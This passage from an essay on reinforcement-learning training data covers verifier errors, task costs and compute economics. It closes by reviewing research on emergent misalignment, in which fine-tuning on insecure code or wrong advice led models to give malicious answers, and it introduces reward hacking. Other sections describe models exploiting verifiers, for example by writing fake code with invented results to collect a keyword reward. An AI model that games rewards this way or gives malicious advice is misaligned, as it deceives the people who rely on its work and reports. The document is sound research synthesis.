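They then ran RL on newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards made training unstable with no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly damaged the model. This is strong evidence that the large gains from spurious rewards depend on the benchmark. Memorised answers may not explain all of those gains, since practice with answer formats would also help more on familiar kinds of problem.

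The scores reported for models before RL may also be too low. Wu and colleagues found that the Qwen model, before RL, did much better without the chat template, the standard markers around a user's message. Much of the apparent gain from RL only brought the model up to that level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar objection to several RL papers, and argue that a model trained with RL should at least outperform the base model with a few worked examples in its prompt.

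### Whether RL elicits or teaches

Elicitation best explains the results from training on one example and with random rewards, at least for Qwen, but these results don't show that RL can only elicit. A stricter test gives the base model many attempts at each problem. If RL only makes the model's better answers more likely, the base model should solve as many problems as the trained model when it gets enough attempts.

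In the arithmetic experiment, correct rewards took the model past its estimated ceiling, which Wu and colleagues based on the untrained model's results with 16 attempts per problem. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, likewise found that RL with correct answers increased the number of problems the model could solve in several attempts. The model trained with wrong answers beat the base model only when each had a single attempt. With more attempts, it solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than the base model. A base model might still catch up after hundreds of attempts, so these tests can't rule out that it already had the abilities but very rarely showed them.

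GRPO can directly reinforce only what the model already writes at least occasionally. It can still build new abilities in stages, if success on easier tasks makes the first successes on harder ones more likely. This account fits the synthetic arithmetic experiments in the previous section, where models learned through RL to solve much longer problems, but only when pretraining had included a little of the relevant context.

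### Where more tasks help

Eliciting skills a model already has and teaching it new ones probably require different numbers of tasks. Rahman and colleagues trained small Qwen and Llama models on 8 to 2,048 tasks. Qwen's scores in mathematics and science were almost the same regardless of the number of tasks, while Llama needed at least 512 to generalise well. The number of tasks did affect Qwen's performance on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data.

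Trained on only eight maths problems, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model came close to its highest training reward after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points on MATH-500. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points. Although the Llama model learned its eight problems faster, it often reached correct answers through reasoning that didn't support them.

SFT on reasoning traces enabled a Llama base model to learn from few RL tasks, and extra pretraining on mathematics strengthened the effect. So the number of tasks RL needs depends partly on the data used in earlier stages.

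More tasks can also help a model that already reasons well. Wang and colleagues applied RL to a small model that DeepSeek had trained on long reasoning traces. Training on one problem raised its OlympiadBench score from 30.2% to 39.3%. With 16 problems it reached 42.4%, and with 1,209 it reached 46.5%. Such a model has less to gain from learning the answer format, which may be why the extra problems mattered more.

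*SCALECUA* (2026) describes an automatic pipeline that produced over 24,000 tasks for agents in desktop and scientific software. Nearly 3,000 of them, about one in eight, passed all the checks. Adding tasks from this pipeline to the RL set raised the score on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, from 64.6% to 68.7%. The gain can't be attributed to quantity alone, because the additions also changed the kind of task and the pipeline covered all ten applications in the test.

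NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra in one RL stage on terminal use, office work, software engineering, search, mathematics, safety and many other areas. It also varied the harness, the software through which an agent acts, so that the model wouldn't depend on one design. A developer aiming for such breadth needs many tasks, even if each skill requires only a few. This agrees with Javanmard and colleagues' view that RL benefits from large datasets of manageable difficulty.

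The number of tasks is a less meaningful measure when a program can generate them without limit. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) cites an earlier project, RLVE, in which training on hundreds of problem generators worked better than training on much larger fixed datasets. The generators adjusted their difficulty to the model, which keeps pass rates in the useful range. The 2026 paper chains generators, using the output of one as the input of the next. A hundred compatible generators would give 10,000 chains of two and a million chains of three.

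Developers can train for longer without adding tasks, and Olmo 3 was still improving when its extended run on the same tasks ended. Some people blamed poor environments for disappointing results from early attempts to scale up RL. The forum post *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) argues that better environments had probably already driven much of the recent progress, so improving them further would continue the trend rather than break it.

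### What makes a verifier sound

A verifier can reward a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies and found that both errors are common.

When rules that compare an answer with a key make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected maths answers, 38.5% were correct and usually differed from the key in formatting or notation. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) adds that papers almost never report which configuration they used.

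Language models used as judges tend to be too lenient. On MATH-500, one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers, while a rule-based checker accepted none. Program tests can also miss errors. In a sample of software repair tasks, researchers found a known-incorrect fix that passed all the tests for 28.5% of the tasks.

Developers of agent tasks now test the verifier before they use it. In *UI-Mate* (2026), the verifier for each computer task must give 0 to the starting state and 1 to a completed one. A verifier that only checks whether any file exists could meet both conditions, so the developers then stress-test it against the instruction. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes reviews to find tests that cover too little or reject valid solutions, audits of real rollouts, and deliberate attempts to cheat.

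A more accurate verifier doesn't always produce a much better model. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that was far more accurate than a standard maths checker but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. In another study, weak program tests inflated the reward during training by about 8 points without changing accuracy on new problems.

### Why some experiments tolerate errors

Suppose a verifier makes random errors, accepting a share f of wrong answers and rejecting a share n of correct ones. The average score for an answer is then f + (1 − f − n) × (true score), where the true score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting the group average removes the constant f, so the useful signal shrinks to 1 − f − n of its original size. With f = 10% and n = 20%, 70% of the signal remains, and the model should learn more slowly but in the right direction. If f and n are both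 50%, no signal remains.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) got results close to this prediction. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write short programs and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of rollouts. The final score stayed within a point of normal training with up to 20% of groups reversed and within about two points at 30%, but fell substantially at 40%. The test had only 90 problems, and the true loss at 20% could be nearly three points.

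Errors in individual rollouts did more harm than errors in whole groups. Reversing the rewards of 10% of rollouts lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while reversing those of 10% of groups lowered it to 0.891. The likely reason is that GRPO compares rewards within a group. If all eight rollouts in a group are correct, reversing all their rewards still leaves them equal, so the model learns nothing from that group. Reversing each reward with a probability of 10% makes them unequal 57% of the time, and the model then learns from a false difference.

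Zhu and Kang came to the opposite conclusion about noise, using wrong answer keys instead of random reversals. They found that at least 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers in the dataset behind *Spurious Rewards* were correct. After removing these, they trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math on the rest. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for the right format. Even with 10% wrong answers, accuracy fell by 1.5 points on average. Five modified algorithms, some designed for noisy rewards, did not recover the lost accuracy.

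The main difference is whether the errors are consistent. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model attempted a problem, so the errors could average out, whereas a wrong answer key gives the same wrong signal every time. Zhu and Kang's wrong keys were also mistakes the model tended to make, so it could be rewarded for repeating them. Its average training reward was 149% higher than with correct keys.

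*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) distinguishes wrong answers that a model can produce from those it can't. The experiments with the sail problem fit this distinction. The MATH500 score was 57.0% when the answer key was changed to 4, which the model sometimes wrote, and 64.4% when it was changed to 929725, which the model presumably never wrote. But the distinction doesn't explain every result. Zhu and Kang also tried random answers, which a model should rarely match, and the model did worse than before training.

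Consistent verifier errors do the most damage when they reward something the model can easily learn. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums with decimals and altered the verifier in controlled ways. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format and ended up almost as accurate as usual. When it accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, accuracy stopped improving early, because within about 50 steps nearly every rollout earned a reward and the groups of rollouts no longer provided a useful training signal.

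In other runs, the verifier accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models added it and mostly kept reasoning properly, though their accuracy levelled off too low. When it was "python", they wrote imitation code with invented results, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Few answers contained the word at first, so the initial error rate did not reveal the problem.

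Tolerance of incorrect rewards also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a Qwen model lost only about four points when 40% of questions had reversed rewards, while a Llama model collapsed at 30%. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, so the literature may overstate RL's tolerance.

The best evidence on ordinary human mistakes comes from Zhu and Kang, who took 600 tasks from BIRD, a public collection in which the model turns questions into database queries. They found errors in 372 of the tasks and corrected them by hand, then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on both the original and corrected versions. The models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the corrected version. Both versions had the same number of tasks, so the whole gain came from their quality.

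## Compute per example and how much an example is worth

Zhu and Kang corrected 372 database tasks by hand, and models trained on the corrected set did clearly better. Nobody would correct web pages by hand, although pretraining also benefits from better text. One reason is that a developer may use thousands of times as much compute on an RL task as on a web page, so a bad task wastes far more compute than a bad page.

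### Operations for a page, a demonstration and a task

A common rule of thumb is that a model uses about 2N operations to generate a token and 6N to train on one, where N is the number of parameters active for each token. Running the model forward takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which gives 2N. Training also runs the model forward, then computes the gradients, which takes about 4N more.

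A model with 100 billion active parameters (N = 10¹¹) might train once on a 1,000-token web page, three times on a 10,000-token demonstration, and on 64 rollouts of 100,000 tokens each for an RL task. The model also has to generate the rollouts, so each of their tokens takes 8N FLOPs.

| Example | Tokens | Operations | Processor time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 1,000 | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 2.4 seconds | 0.15 cents |
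| Demonstration | 30,000, counting repeats | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 72 seconds | 4.5 cents |
| RL task | 6.4 million | 5.1 × 10¹⁸ | 11 hours | $26 |

The last two columns are rough estimates for a processor with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, about that of an Nvidia H100. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, assumes a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per processor-hour, with the hardware running at 15–35% of its peak speed in pretraining and SFT but only 5–20% in RL. RL uses the hardware less efficiently because the model spends much of the time generating text. The columns use the middle of each range. Across the full ranges, the RL task would cost between $11 and $85.

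One visit to the RL task therefore takes about 280 times as many operations as the demonstration and 8,500 times as many as the page. The true ratios are probably larger, because the rule of thumb leaves out the computation for attention, which grows with the length of the text.

With 10²⁵ operations, the developer could train on 17 billion pages or make about two million visits to RL tasks. Tasks can be repeated, so a set the size of Olmo 3's, with 105,000 tasks, would use up those operations in 19 epochs.

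The same arithmetic shows which quality checks are practical. If the 100-billion-parameter model graded web pages, reading each page would take 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, a third of the compute for training on that page. A developer who kept one page in ten would use over three times as much compute for grading as for training. This is why pipelines like FineWeb's grade pages with small classifiers.

For the RL task, the developer could first run 16 rollouts without training to measure the pass rate. This would take 3.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, which is over 500 times the compute for a page but 6% of the compute for a visit to the task. If the test is reliable, it saves compute when more than about one task in 16 would have given no learning signal.

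### A simple model of the trade-off

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between more examples and better ones. The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose the developer prepares n tasks at a cost of c each and spends k on compute for each one. The budget is B = n(c + k), and the value of the training is

V = nᵃ · cᵇ, with a greater than b.

The exponent a measures how much additional tasks help, and b measures how much better preparation helps. If a is 0.5, for example, four times as many tasks give twice the value. The best preparation cost follows in three steps:

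1. The budget determines the number of tasks: n = B / (c + k). The value is therefore Bᵃ · cᵇ / (c + k)ᵃ.
2. Raising c slightly improves each task but leaves money for fewer of them. At the best c, the two effects cancel, so b/c = a/(c + k).
3. Solving for c gives c = k · b/(a − b).

The best preparation cost is proportional to the compute cost, so preparation always takes the same share of the budget, b/a. The number of tasks falls as compute per task rises. The table shows two cases with a budget of $10 million and a = 0.5. Compute costs $26 per task in the first, as estimated above, and $480 in the second, an industry figure discussed below.

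| b | Compute per task | Best preparation cost | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $26 | $26 | 192,000 |
| 0.25 | $480 | $480 | 10,400 |
| 0.05 | $26 | $2.90 | 346,000 |
| 0.05 | $480 | $53 | 18,750 |

In both cases, the higher compute cost means the developer should use about 18 times fewer tasks and spend about 18 times more on preparing each one. A developer might therefore reasonably choose fewer and better examples late in training even if the model learned the same way at every stage, so the pattern alone is weak evidence that later stages need less data.

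For pretraining, the formula gives a budget of at most a fraction of a cent per page, which pays for a classifier but not for a human reader. For SFT, it gives a few cents per demonstration, which is enough for a teacher model that could write a 10,000-token answer for about a cent, but far too little for a person. Yet Meta paid annotators to write its Llama 2 demonstrations. The formula fails in that case because it treats more examples as always adding value, while Meta had found that tens of thousands were enough.

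The formula also fails if b is as large as a. It then implies that spending more on each task and making fewer of them is always better, until the whole budget goes into a single task. In practice the returns from preparation run out, because further checking adds nothing once a verifier is sound.

Harder tasks usually take more expert time to write and lead to longer rollouts, so k rises with c. Some costs don't depend on the number of tasks. If a program that costs $50,000 to write produces 100,000 different puzzles, the average cost is 50 cents per puzzle, but generating one more costs almost nothing. A developer with such a program should use many more tasks than the formula gives, as long as the model still learns from them.

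The formula gives every task some positive value, but a bad task can do harm. For example, adding more tasks with the verifier that rewarded the word "python" would not have helped. When cheap preparation risks such an error, the developer should spend enough to rule it out before weighing quality against quantity.

### Mechanize's argument for expensive tasks

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, used similar reasoning to predict what AI companies would pay for RL tasks. They wrote it for Mechanize, a company that builds such tasks for AI developers, so it would benefit if customers accepted the argument. Their calculation, from August 2025, is easy to check:

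1. xAI charged customers $15 per million tokens for the output of its Grok 4 model. Compute used for RL could have earned this price, so the price measures what the compute is worth.
2. In the company's experience, rollouts on the most advanced tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens. Lengths seemed to be growing fivefold a year, so they would soon reach 500,000.
3. With 64 rollouts per task, the compute for one visit would cost 500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480.
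4. Developers use a task in several research and production runs. Five uses would bring the total to $2,400.

Erdil and colleagues argue that data and compute are complementary, so a developer who spends $2,400 on compute for a task and only $100 on the task itself wastes much of the compute. They predicted that within about a year, AI companies would pay a few thousand dollars per task. They also expected companies to move away from tasks generated automatically or written by large numbers of low-paid contractors.

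The allocation model supports this only if preparation improves tasks enough. With b = 0.25, a developer who spends $100 per task instead of the ideal $2,400 gets 37% less value from the same budget. With b = 0.05, the ideal is $267, and spending $100 loses under 2% of the value, while spending $2,400 loses 17%. High compute costs are a reason to spend more on tasks, but how much more depends on how much the extra spending improves them, and Erdil and colleagues give no measurements of that.

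One of their inputs also appears to be wrong. They take the group size of 64 from the training of DeepSeek-R1, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives 16 rollouts per question, both for R1-Zero, the first version, and for the first RL stage of R1. With 16 rollouts, the cost falls from $480 to $120 per use and from $2,400 to $600 over five uses. R1-Zero's whole run of 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step, covered its questions 1.6 times, or about 26 rollouts per question.

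Larger groups may still make sense for harder tasks. If a model solves a task 2% of the time, a group of 16 rollouts has a 28% chance of including a success, and a group of 64 has a 73% chance. Kourabi and Patel (2026) also note in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that harder tasks generally need more rollouts. So the higher number is plausible for the difficult tasks Mechanize has in mind, though it doesn't describe DeepSeek-R1.

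The price per token could overstate or understate the developer's compute cost. It includes a profit margin on top of the hardware cost, but it covers only generating the text, while RL also requires training on it. For 64 rollouts of 100,000 tokens, Mechanize's method gives $96, just above the range of $11 to $85 estimated above for a 100-billion-parameter model. A discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, includes a wider estimate of $10 to $1,000 of compute for a hard software engineering task, based on 100 to 1,000 rollouts at 10 cents to $1 each. One commenter thought this was too low by a factor of 10 or 100.

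### What RL tasks cost in 2026

The best evidence on prices comes from Barber and Denain, who gathered information from 18 people at AI developers and companies that sell RL environments, and published the results through Epoch AI in early 2026. Several of these people said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. Especially complex software tasks could cost $20,000, but this was rare.

Mechanize's forecast was thus partly right about halfway through its one-year period. Buyers were already paying hundreds of dollars per task, but a few thousand was still above the usual range. These prices don't show whether the forecast had come true by August 2026. Barber and Denain also mention Mechanize's figure of $2,400 but don't check it independently.

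Prices are only a rough guide to quality, partly because they depend on whether other developers can use the task. Two founders of environment companies said that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. A $2,000 exclusive task might therefore be no better than a non-exclusive one that costs $400 to $500.

Environments can add to the cost. A working copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one person mentioned around $300,000 for a good replica of a complex product such as Slack, a workplace messaging service. A single environment can support hundreds of tasks. With 200 tasks, the website copy adds $100 per task and the Slack replica adds $1,500. Developers also keep environments for later models. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies, and that developers reuse records of earlier attempts in stages such as midtraining.

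At the estimated $26 per visit, a $1,000 task costs as much as the compute for about 38 visits. That would be hard to justify for a single visit, but it makes sense if the developer uses the task many times, trains with much longer rollouts, or gains far more from it than from a cheap task.

The forecast that developers would abandon automatic generation has less support. Kourabi and Patel describe a pipeline, SWE-rebench, that started with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Among other conditions, the project's tests had to fail before the change and pass after it. This left 21,336 tasks, or about 5%. Another method uses a language model to introduce bugs into working programs, then keeps the bugs that make at least one test fail. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. At $1,000 each, that many tasks would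 have cost nearly $25 million.

Developers can combine automatic generation with expert work, and they pay for both. Kourabi and Patel think leading companies run pipelines like these for code while paying doctors, lawyers and finance professionals to design tasks in their fields. Code is unusually cheap to prepare because it comes with existing tests, whereas a realistic accounting task may have no ready-made verifier.

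The same task can also be used for SFT, which takes much less compute. Three passes over one successful attempt of 100,000 tokens take 1.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, 1/28 as many as RL with 64 rollouts. One of the people who spoke to Barber and Denain said SFT was practical when good attempts were easy to produce but reliable grading was hard. Another said that companies that trail the leaders were more interested in SFT, partly because large-scale RL is difficult to set up.

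### Why spending on tasks may stay below spending on compute

A more cautious forecast than Mechanize's is that developers will spend about a tenth as much on RL environments as on RL compute. They can buy more compute from an industry that already produces it at scale, but they can't expand the supply of good tasks as quickly. This fits what sellers told Barber and Denain, that quality control was the main bottleneck. Finding experts was easier than supervising them and making sure they didn't have a language model write the tasks.

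The available figures are broadly consistent with a large gap, but none shows RL compute separately. Anthropic had talked about putting more than $1 billion into RL environments over the following year, according to a September 2025 report by The Information. Barber and Denain compare this with OpenAI's projected $19 billion for research and development compute in 2026, but OpenAI was the larger company at the time.

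Comparisons of Anthropic's spending on compute and on environments give very different ratios. Epoch AI counts the $4.1 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on training models in 2025 as its research and development compute, which is about four times the $1 billion discussed for environments. Josh You writes in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that by the third quarter of 2026, the company was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, or close to $40 billion a year. That is about 40 times the sum for environments, but it includes the cost of serving customers. The $1 billion was only a plan under discussion, and actual spending may have been higher or lower.

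Even a reliable ratio of one to ten would not show that developers consider task quality unimportant. In the allocation model, this ratio would mean that b is about an eleventh of a. But companies might want to spend much more on good tasks and be unable to find enough of them.

### How much information a long rollout provides

Another way to compare examples is by how much information they provide per unit of compute, as Toby Ord does in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, every token provides some information. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a model that has already learned a lot can predict most of the text, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits for most of pretraining.

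In RL with a pass-or-fail verifier, the model may write thousands or millions of tokens before it learns whether it succeeded. That result provides at most one bit. For a pass rate of p, the average amount is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

This equals 1 bit at a pass rate of 50%, but falls to 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%, because a predictable result provides little information. The table applies Ord's argument to the 100-billion-parameter model, with 64 rollouts per RL task.

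| Example | Information, at most | Operations per bit |
|---|---|---|
| Web page of 1,000 tokens | 3,000 bits | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| RL task, 1,000-token rollouts, 50% pass rate | 64 bits | 8 × 10¹⁴ |
| RL task, 100,000-token rollouts, 50% pass rate | 64 bits | 8 × 10¹⁶ |
| RL task, 100,000-token rollouts, 2% pass rate | 9 bits | 6 × 10¹⁷ |

For the long rollouts at a 50% pass rate, each bit of information takes 400,000 times as much compute as in pretraining. Ord estimates that this ratio is generally between 1,000 and 1,000,000, and he expects it to grow as developers train models on longer tasks.

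Ord warns that these figures are upper limits, since a model may not learn everything an example offers. Some bits also matter more than others. Whether a solution works is nearly always relevant, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment rarely is. He suspects that RL's low information rate limits the breadth of a model's abilities more than their depth. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that developers never planned for, but RL mainly improves the skills they choose to train. He cites DeepMind's older game-playing systems, which became superhuman at one game without getting better at others.

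R1-Zero improved greatly with little information from rewards. DeepSeek trained it from a base model using RL without SFT, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run had 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts, or about 5.3 million in total. At one bit each, their pass-or-fail results would fit in less than 700 kilobytes. Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion pretraining tokens, at 3 bits each, would provide about 2 terabytes, or about three million times as much.

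*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) offers an explanation. A demonstration contains many bits, but nothing in it marks which ones matter, so in SFT the model has to learn the writer's phrasing along with the method. An RL task with k rollouts provides only k · H(p) bits, but they all concern whether the answer was right. Over many rollouts, features that lead to success are rewarded consistently, while the effects of irrelevant features cancel out.

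If this is correct, RL should need to change the model less than SFT does. To test this, the researchers froze the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and added adjustments controlled by 13 numbers (26 bytes), which they trained on the 7,500 problems in GSM8K's training set. RL raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while SFT on worked solutions raised it to only 83%. SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL.

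The experiment is good evidence that RL can use a small update more effectively than SFT, but weaker evidence that 26 bytes can teach a model to reason. In another of the paper's comparisons, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before any further training, so a large part of the rise from 76% may come from giving answers in the right format. The model had already been through instruction training, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Like the 545-byte program for Olmo 3, the update may therefore mostly elicit abilities the model already had.

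Comparisons between commercial models also suggest that information per token is a poor measure of value. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not reflect what RL adds. Figures from his post appear in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
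| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI built o1 and o3 on the same base model as GPT-4o and relied on post-training for the improvement. GPT-4.5 had much better pretraining but a lower index than either o1 or o3. Ord's suspicion about breadth could still be right, because an index based on benchmarks may favour the subjects that developers chose for RL. The reasoning models also use more compute per question because they write long chains of thought when they answer.

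Developers can also try to get more information from each rollout. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) describes process rewards, which score the individual steps of a solution and so recover some of the detailed feedback that SFT provides. If a verifier gave a separate pass or fail for each of 100 steps, a rollout could provide up to 100 bits. For the long rollouts in the table above, that would reduce the gap with pretraining from 400,000-fold to 4,000-fold.

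Written criticism can convey even more. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) reports that training with written critiques of earlier failures took less than half as many steps as training with scores alone. But the trained system writes prompts for another model, so the reduction may not carry over to ordinary RL.

Models can learn to exploit richer feedback. DeepSeek's developers decided against using neural networks to score either the individual reasoning steps or the final answers of R1-Zero. They had found that models learned to exploit such scorers in large-scale RL, and retraining the scorers would have taken more compute. One bit of reliable feedback may therefore be more useful than a hundred bits that the model can manipulate.

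Ord has also argued that RL scales poorly in practice. On one of OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times more RL compute raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times more compute for answering questions raised it from about 20% to 80%. He estimated from this that RL would need 10,000 times more compute to match the larger gain. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the chart has few points and no numbers on its compute axis. It also cites a newer RL method whose scores rose more than twice as fast with added compute as GRPO's, though in much smaller runs. Better and more varied tasks have probably also improved the returns from RL since o1. If so, those returns depend partly on data quality, and an early curve can't show their limits.

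### RL's share of training compute

Few developers publish how they divide compute between stages, and the available figures don't all measure the same thing. Kourabi and Patel estimated in January 2026 that the developers of Qwen spent about 5% as much compute on post-training as on pretraining, and that Google spent less than 5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google increased the share for Gemini 3, but they believed it was still small compared with other companies' shares.

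Composer 1.5, a coding model from the software company Cursor, is at the other extreme. According to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied, Cursor disclosed that it had spent more compute on RL for this model than went into pretraining its base model. The article concludes that the same is now true of the leading AI companies in general, but one specialised coding model is weak evidence for that.

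| Model | What the figure covers | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | RL, in operations | under 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | all post-training, outside estimate | under 5% |
| Qwen (early 2026) | all post-training, outside estimate | about 5% |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | extension of RL only, in processor time | about 12% |
| Composer 1.5 (2026) | RL post-training, as the company disclosed | over 100% |

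The amount of compute used for RL relative to pretraining depends on whether it is measured in operations or processor time. Epoch AI assumes that hardware works about half as efficiently in RL as in pretraining, so a developer that uses 5% as many operations for RL as for pretraining may use about 10% as much processor time.

For the most capable models, only total training compute is known. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ operations, and the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification on Twitter that this includes RL. RL's share can't be worked out from the total, but the number of tasks a developer can use depends heavily on it. If the 100-billion-parameter model above had a total of 10²⁶ operations, RL at 5% of pretraining compute would allow about 930,000 task visits. If RL used as much compute as pretraining,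 it would allow nearly ten million. At $1,000 per task, a new task for every visit would then cost almost $10 billion, while the compute would cost around $250 million. A developer on that scale would have to reuse its tasks many times or generate most of them automatically.

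## What wrong or harmful examples do at each stage

A mistake in late training data might do more damage than the same mistake in a web page used for pretraining, which would be another reason to hold late data to stricter standards. The experiments on wrong reasoning traces and faulty verifiers mostly measured whether models still got the right answer, but bad examples can also change how a model treats people. Researchers have tested this in pretraining, SFT and RL.

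### Six thousand answers with insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the assistant didn't mention. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It did not appear when the code was secure, or when the data presented the flaws as teaching material. The flawed code alone can't explain the change, and the model seems to have learned to act like an assistant that would supply such code without a warning.

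In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect well beyond code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set and tested it on 44 unrelated prompts, counting an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical. All the sets of wrong answers caused misalignment, and none of the correct sets did. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad advice about cars suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

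Mathematics was one of the eight fields, so deliberately wrong maths answers can evidently do this kind of harm. The wrong reasoning traces that helped student models came from real attempts to solve the problems, but those experiments didn't test for misalignment.

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into many features. One feature, which responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, was more active in every misaligned model. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, including villains, who are more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad advice. On this account, training on bad advice makes the model more likely to imitate a villain's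 other behavior too.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, support this with evidence from four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for text that matched these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. On this account, a few thousand bad SFT examples are enough because they elicit something the model already learned in pretraining, as LIMA's thousand good examples did.

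### How much bad data it takes and how little good data reverses it

Wang and colleagues also mixed right and wrong answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong (1,500 examples), but for code it took 75% (4,500). The villain feature became more active at just 5%, when the behavioural tests still showed no misalignment. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports a lower threshold: GPT-4o became much less accurate and less safe with 10% wrong data. That paper counts lost technical performance as well as misbehaviour, so the two thresholds don't measure the same thing.

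The effect also varies between models. Wang and colleagues cite a project in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, both with over 200 billion parameters. Differences in measurement may explain part of this disagreement. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that reported rates depend heavily on the test questions, the judge and the cut-off for a bad answer, and that a model that has only become less capable can look misaligned. In its tests of eight models and 13 datasets, models with similar overall rates often misbehaved in different ways.

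Reversing the damage took little data. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 insecure answers and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 updates of four examples each, or at most 140 examples, misaligned answers had almost disappeared. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, although that model was still more likely to write insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models usually learn the intended task before they become misaligned, so stopping training early can often avoid the problem while keeping over 90% of the task performance.

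These remedies may seem more effective than they are. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide the misbehaviour so that it appears only in particular contexts. Diluting the bad data isn't dependable either. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), adding ordinary conversations to bad financial, medical or sports advice reduced misalignment slightly in some cases but didn't remove it.

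### RL tasks that reward cheating

In RL, a harmful example is usually a task with a loophole that lets the model earn the reward without doing the work. Researchers call exploiting such a loophole reward hacking. The verifier's error in these cases is consistent rather than random.

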